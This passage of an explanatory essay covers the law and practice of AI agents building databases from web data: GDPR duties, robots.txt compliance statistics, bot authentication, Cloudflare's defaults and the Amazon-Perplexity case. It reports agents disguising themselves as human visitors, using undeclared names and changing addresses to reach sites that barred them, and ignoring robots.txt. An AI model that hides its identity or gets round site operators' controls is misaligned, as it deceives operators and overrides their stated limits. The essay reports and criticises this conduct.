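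The Department of War holds that the law and the government, not a supplier, should set the limits. Its AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that the Department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal".

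Both sides therefore say they oppose mass surveillance, but they seem to mean different things by it. If the term covers only what is already illegal, Anthropic's restriction adds nothing to a contract for lawful uses. If it also covers buying records legally and having an agent combine them, the restriction forbids something the contract would otherwise allow. The Department can fairly object that an unelected company would then decide how the government may use its lawful powers. Anthropic can reply that a supplier may refuse work it considers harmful, and that the Department is free to buy elsewhere.

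The restriction would have been hard to police in any case, because it depended on the Department keeping its word. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see how the Department used the model, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because his department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, one of them, in California, ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though it said the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

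On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before.

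These cases concern the penalties imposed on Anthropic, so they won't settle whether the government may use agents to combine data it has lawfully bought about Americans.

### What data protection law requires

European law restricts the collection of personal data even when the data are public. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who is identified or could be, so Chen and colleagues understate its reach when they argue that it protects people only where there are explicit identifiers. Under recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If an agent can name the author of a set of posts for $4, those posts are more likely to count as personal data than they were when identifying the author took an investigator a day.

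A company that collects personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For web collection, it usually claims a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Article 5 requires it to have a specific purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and keep the data accurate. Under Article 14, it must normally tell people within a month that it has their data and where the data came from, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. Even if the company meets these requirements, a website's terms may still prohibit the collection.

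Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules can also cover facts that reveal those matters indirectly, such as a partner's name. An agent could therefore create sensitive data by combining ordinary columns, even if the user never asked for it.

The same court accepted a version of the aggregation argument in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment. It reasoned that searching for a name brings together facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. A person can therefore sometimes make a search engine remove a link even though the original page may lawfully stay online. A finished profile seems to raise the same concern more strongly, because the facts are already combined.

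Responsibility falls mainly on the controller, which the GDPR defines as whoever decides why and how to process the data. An agent can't be a controller because it isn't a legal person. If a recruitment firm tells an agent to research applicants, the firm is normally the controller, even if the agent chose every website. The company that runs the model is often a processor, which handles data on the firm's behalf and has narrower duties. If that company uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too.

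The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a very similar law, took the same view in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026). It holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It also warns against defining a purpose too broadly just to suit an open-ended task. An organisation would struggle to defend telling an agent to "find out everything about this applicant" rather than giving it a limited task, such as "check that this applicant holds a nursing licence".

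People also have rights to see, correct and sometimes erase their data, and a database needs a way to handle these requests. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that compiles well-known experts' public work into files that agents can use. According to the paper, those experts have no process for correcting or removing the released profiles. It recommends that any hosted version name a contact, publish a response time, show a history of corrections and remove profiles promptly on request.

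The GDPR doesn't cover national security or purely personal activities, such as keeping an address book, although publishing a list of people online generally goes beyond personal use. It is also hard to enforce across borders. In 2024, the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photographs on the public web. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

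## What website operators observe and what they may forbid

Data protection law protects the people described in a database, but building one also affects the operators of the websites that supply the facts. Every page an agent opens uses an operator's server, and the agent doesn't look at the advertisements that may pay for that server. Operators can see these visits in their server logs, which typically record the time of each request, the network address it came from and a label called the user agent, which is meant to identify the visiting software. Any program can send any name, so the label doesn't prove which software made the request.

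### How much traffic comes from agents

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, can observe an unusually wide range of web traffic because more than 20% of web domains use it. It estimates that 57.5% of all web requests come from automated systems, according to The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. That total covers far more than AI, including ordinary search engines and attackers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites a Cloudflare figure showing that AI bots alone made up 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025.

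Most crawling, in which a bot systematically works through a site's pages, isn't done for a particular user. Cloudflare attributes 51.8% of it to training AI models, 36.6% to mixed purposes and 8.6% to search. Bots that act only for users therefore account for at most the remaining 3% of the crawling Cloudflare recognises. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and plans to sell one for charging them, so it benefits if website owners worry about bots.

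Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, had no such product to sell. They analysed about 40 days of logs from 36 websites run by their university, Duke, in February and March 2025:

| Visitor | Purpose | Share of visits | Data downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | Fetching pages for ChatGPT's users | 0.40% | 0.98 GB |
| GPTBot | Collecting training data for OpenAI | 0.16% | 0.25 GB |
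| ClaudeBot | Collecting training data for Anthropic | 0.09% | 0.09 GB |
| Googlebot | Indexing pages for Google's search engine | 1.19% | 0.85 GB |
| All known bots | | 41.7% | 16.7 GB |

OpenAI's bot for users' requests made 2.5 times as many visits as its training crawler and downloaded about four times as much data, but both were a tiny part of the traffic. The figures are old, and agents' share has probably grown a lot since.

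Logs also undercount agents. Wang and colleagues had seven browsing agents visit a test website, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. Such agents often control an ordinary browser, so their requests look much like a person's. A scraper written by a coding agent is hard to attribute because it looks like any other script. Nobody knows how much traffic comes from agents building databases.

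How much a bot's visit costs a website operator depends on which page the bot requests. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which the foundation keeps ready on servers near them, while bots also request obscure pages that its central servers have to supply. The foundation also has a financial interest, because it sells a data feed to heavy users, but its explanation makes sense. It applies to building databases too, since a table of every lighthouse on a long coast needs many pages that almost nobody else reads.

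One agent reading a few thousand pages across many sites puts little load on each. A careless scraper can put far more load on a site, because it may send hundreds of requests a minute to one small server. Stating a request limit in advance, as Goldsmith-Pinkham did, helps prevent this.

### A request that nothing enforces

On most sites, the operator uses a small public text file called robots.txt to list which parts of the site each named bot may visit. The file can also include a rule for all other bots. Some operators also ask bots to wait a certain time between pages. The format dates from a 1994 proposal, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a formal standard in 2022.

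The file works only if a bot fetches it, finds the rules that apply to it and chooses to follow them. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the standard provides no enforcement on the server, so a bot that ignores the file still gets the page. To keep bots out, the operator needs something else, such as a login page or software that refuses their requests.

People disagree about whether an agent should obey a site's robots.txt file when it fetches a page for one user. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Perplexity replied that an assistant answering a user's question isn't a crawler.

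The argument that an agent acting for a person need not follow robots.txt has some merit. Nobody expects browsers to consult robots.txt, and if the travel writer may open the tourist board's page in her browser, it seems odd that she may not send an agent to read it for her. But the argument gets weaker as the job gets bigger. An agent that copies all of a site's 4,000 entries into a table is also acting for one person, but the site's operator can't distinguish it from a crawler. The number of pages and whether the agent keeps what it reads seem better tests than whether a person asked. The argument also doesn't justify disguising an agent.

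### Which bots comply

Kim and colleagues tested compliance on one busy university site by changing its robots.txt file every two weeks. One version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another allowed most of them into only one section, and the strictest barred most of them entirely. The table shows the share of each visitor's behaviour that complied:

| Visitor | Wait 30 seconds | Visit one section only | Visit nothing |
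|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Python-requests | 46% | 5% | 1% |
| Headless Chrome | 4% | 28% | 1% |

The first column overstates the bots' compliance. Kim and colleagues counted a visitor that requested only one page as having waited, and many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. Oddly, ChatGPT-User obeyed the total ban perfectly but mostly ignored the partial one. It may have been following an old version of the file, since bots of its kind seldom reread it.

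The last two rows matter most for databases. Requests is a common Python library for downloading pages, and headless Chrome is a browser that a program runs without a visible window. Coding agents often write scrapers with such tools. Neither tool checks robots.txt unless the programmer adds that step, so a scraper can ignore the site operator's wishes even if nobody decided that it should.

Whether a robots.txt file stops an automated visitor can depend on the tool. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) put a robots.txt file listing common bots on a test site. Scrapy, a scraping program that obeys the file by default, stopped, but none of the six browsing agents did. This is weak evidence of disobedience, because the researchers had told the agents to visit, and an agent using an ordinary browser's name may not have matched any name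 on the list. But it shows that a site can't rely on the file to keep agents out. A user who wants an agent to respect robots.txt should tell it to check the file and look for that check in the scraper's code.

The Duke results come from one site in early 2025, and some visitors may have been using another bot's name. These results can't show how today's agents behave, but the test would be easy to repeat with current coding agents.

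### Proving who is visiting

Cryptography can solve the problem of bots using false names. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The bot uses the secret key to sign part of each request, and the website checks the signature with the published key. An impostor using the bot's name can't produce its signature without the secret key.

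The system is voluntary, though. A valid signature proves which operator sent a request, but an unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. Wang and colleagues warn that self-identification therefore can't detect deliberately hidden agents.

A signature may also identify the company whose servers an agent runs on, rather than the customer operating the agent. If thousands of customers use those servers, a site may trust the company but not all its customers. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, Cloudflare, July 2026) proposes adding a note to each request that names the operator and states how the operator will use the content.

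They also describe a new signal that sites can put in robots.txt to state what a visitor may do with their pages:

| Signal | What the site permits | What it would mean for a database |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Interacting, but storing and reusing nothing | The agent may not record the value |
| Reference | Indexing, quoting excerpts and linking back | A value with a short excerpt and a link is probably acceptable |
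| Full | Summarising and reproducing | The agent may keep a copy of the page |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, since Cloudflare didn't design the signal with databases in mind. "Reference" would suit the excerpts and addresses that Afonso and colleagues require. Cloudflare is adding the signal to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. Like the rest of the file, the signal is only a stated preference, but Cloudflare says it will withdraw its "Verified" label from bots that abuse the signal.

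None of this is a settled standard. The IETF set up working groups on bot authentication and on AI preferences in 2025. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues still called Web Bot Auth "emerging", and in July Cloudflare was only testing its new signal. Websites can choose among several competing files, including ai.txt and llms.txt, none of which is enforced.

### Cloudflare's new defaults

Few website owners change their settings, so Cloudflare, which serves a fifth of the web's domains, can alter agents' access by changing a default. In the same announcement, Cloudflare divided AI traffic into search, training and agents. It defines agents as automated visitors acting for a person, usually in real time, a category that includes ChatGPT-User and models that control a browser.

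From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains block training and agent bots on pages with advertisements but allow search bots. They also block crawlers that combine search with training, such as Google's, on those pages. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Owners can change the setting. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers* reports that the defaults also apply to existing customers on the free plan.

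The policy settles the dispute over users' agents in favour of site owners, at least on pages with advertisements. On Marrow, the coastguard's register probably has no advertisements, so it would stay open to agents. The hotel and tour websites that announce when visitors may climb the towers probably have them, so the column on visitor access would be affected most.

The default may also penalise honesty, because it works best on agents that identify themselves, while an agent that resembles an ordinary visitor may get through. Lee and Becker hope to reverse that incentive by giving honest bots more access. That will work only if enough site owners admit agents and Cloudflare gets better at recognising agents that don't identify themselves.

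Payment could eventually replace some blocking. Cloudflare has a waiting list for a system that lets publishers charge for each request. At a hypothetical price of one cent per page, reading 5,000 pages would cost $50, which most research projects could afford. At one dollar per page, the same job would cost $5,000, which would be too expensive for many of them.

### Computer-access law and Amazon's case against Perplexity

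The main American law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Breaching a site's terms of service is not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court warned that treating every such breach as a crime would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* explains that a violation requires getting past a barrier such as a password or a technical block.

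The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then reasoned in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that public pages have no such barrier. Most databases of public facts therefore seem safe from the CFAA in those states. But hiQ, which had scraped public profiles, didn't win in the end, because a lower court later found that it had breached its contract with LinkedIn.

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns pages behind a login. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised the assistant as a human shopper. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon, relying on an earlier case that Facebook had won against a company acting with Facebook users' permission (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit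 suspended the order during the appeal, then set the order aside on 4 August.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA applies to whoever accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The user, not Perplexity, therefore accesses Amazon with the assistant's help.

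The judges kept the ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

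Amazon then changed its approach. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them.

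Who counts as accessing a site may depend on where a coding agent's request starts. When Claude Code or Codex runs a scraper on the user's own computer, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the user is accessing the site. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, those servers contact the site, and the ruling does not settle that case. The user may face legal risk either way. In a comment below McCarthy's analysis of the ruling, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead.

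### Contracts, copyright and the EU's database right

Terms of service are most likely to bind someone who has agreed to them, usually by opening an account. In 2024, a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. An agent that registers an account to reach one more source may be overstepping its task, and it may also commit the user to a contract that forbids the whole project.

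Copyright is less of an obstacle, because it doesn't protect facts. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that a telephone company couldn't stop a competitor from copying the names and numbers in its directory. Anyone may record that a lighthouse is 22 metres tall. But copyright can protect the photograph and description beside that figure, so an agent that saves whole pages as evidence may need permission or a legal exception.

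The European Union goes further with its 1996 directive on databases, which gives a separate right to anyone who has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, the owner can forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part of the contents, even if every entry is a bare fact. Repeatedly taking small parts can also infringe the right, so spreading a scraper's work over many days is no defence.

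The investment has to go into gathering existing data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that the cost of creating data doesn't count. If Marrow were in the EU, the coastguard might therefore have no database right in a register that it produces simply by running the lights. A hobbyist who had spent years collecting tower heights from archives might well have one.

A 2019 EU directive makes copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. For scientific research, research organisations may copy any material they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it. Others may copy such material for mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. A robots.txt file might count as such a reservation. If it does, a company that ignores it could lose the exception it relies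 on.

### How blocking skews the data

When sites refuse agents, the missing data are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose an agent surveys the price of a room at 200 hotels. The 120 whose sites admit agents charge an average of $40, and the 80 whose sites block them charge an average of $55. The true average is $46, but the agent's table gives $40. Each price in the table is correct, and searching the 120 open sites more thoroughly won't fix the average.

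*terms.txt* reports that by April 2024, robots.txt files barred AI crawlers from more than 5% of the text in several large web collections used for AI, and from more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. A year earlier there had been almost no such restrictions. An agent that obeyed similar rules would lose the best-maintained sources first and might replace them with outdated ones.

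The gaps also depend on whose agent does the work. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the 50 largest sources in a collection of images with captions. Only 0.6% of the items came from sites that barred every bot named in their files. But about half came from sites with a rule for GPTBot, and 93.1% of those came from sites that barred it completely, so GPTBot would lose about 48% of the collection if it obeyed. A bot that no site had named could lose far less. GPTBot collects training data, so these rules may not apply to an agent working for a user, but sites can name such agents in their rules too.

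Site policies can create a false trend. If an agent repeats the hotel survey next year and 30 expensive hotels have started blocking it, the average price will seem to fall. A second agent is a poor check because the same sites will probably block it too. That also makes it unreliable to estimate the number of missing rows by comparing the two agents' results.

An agent should therefore record "access refused" separately from "not found", along with the date and the site. Afonso and colleagues' gap records could easily include these details. The reviewer can then see whether refusals cluster among expensive hotels or in one country. If the sites' terms allow it, a person can also open a random sample of the blocked sites in a browser and enter the values by hand. Checking 20 of the 80 blocked hotels would give a rough idea of how far the $40 figure is from the true value.

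### Open access and the owner's choice

Site owners have a good case for forbidding agents when those agents replace the readers who pay for a site. Lee and Becker describe the old bargain, in which search engines copied pages and sent visitors back. An agent may take the one fact its user wanted and send no visitors. If enough agents do that to a local news site, it may stop publishing those facts. Owners also pay for the extra traffic, and they need a way to stop scrapers that overload their servers.

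The case for open access is strongest when the owner would rather avoid scrutiny. A retailer that charges some customers more than others has a reason to block a researcher comparing prices. If terms of service could make that research illegal, the companies most in need of study could exempt themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-access laws. Restrictions also favour large companies. The Batch argues that smaller AI developers will suffer most because they can't afford agreements with publishers, and university researchers probably face the same problem.

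Goldman sees no easy answer. If contracts can ban agents from any site, ordinary people may break the law by not reading the terms of every page they use. But operators need some legal power against hostile traffic, and he expects them to claim more than they need.

The two sides conflict less over public facts than over commercial content. A researcher who reads a few hundred pages slowly, under her own name, and publishes a table that links back to them does the owners very little harm and may send them readers. A company that copies an entire price list every hour to undercut its author is doing something quite different, even if it uses the same agent. Robots.txt has no standard way to distinguish these two uses, which is a good reason to develop the newer signals.

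For official records, offering a download is often better than allowing open scraping or blocking it. If the Marrow coastguard published its register as a single file, it would serve one request instead of hundreds, and the agent would get every row.
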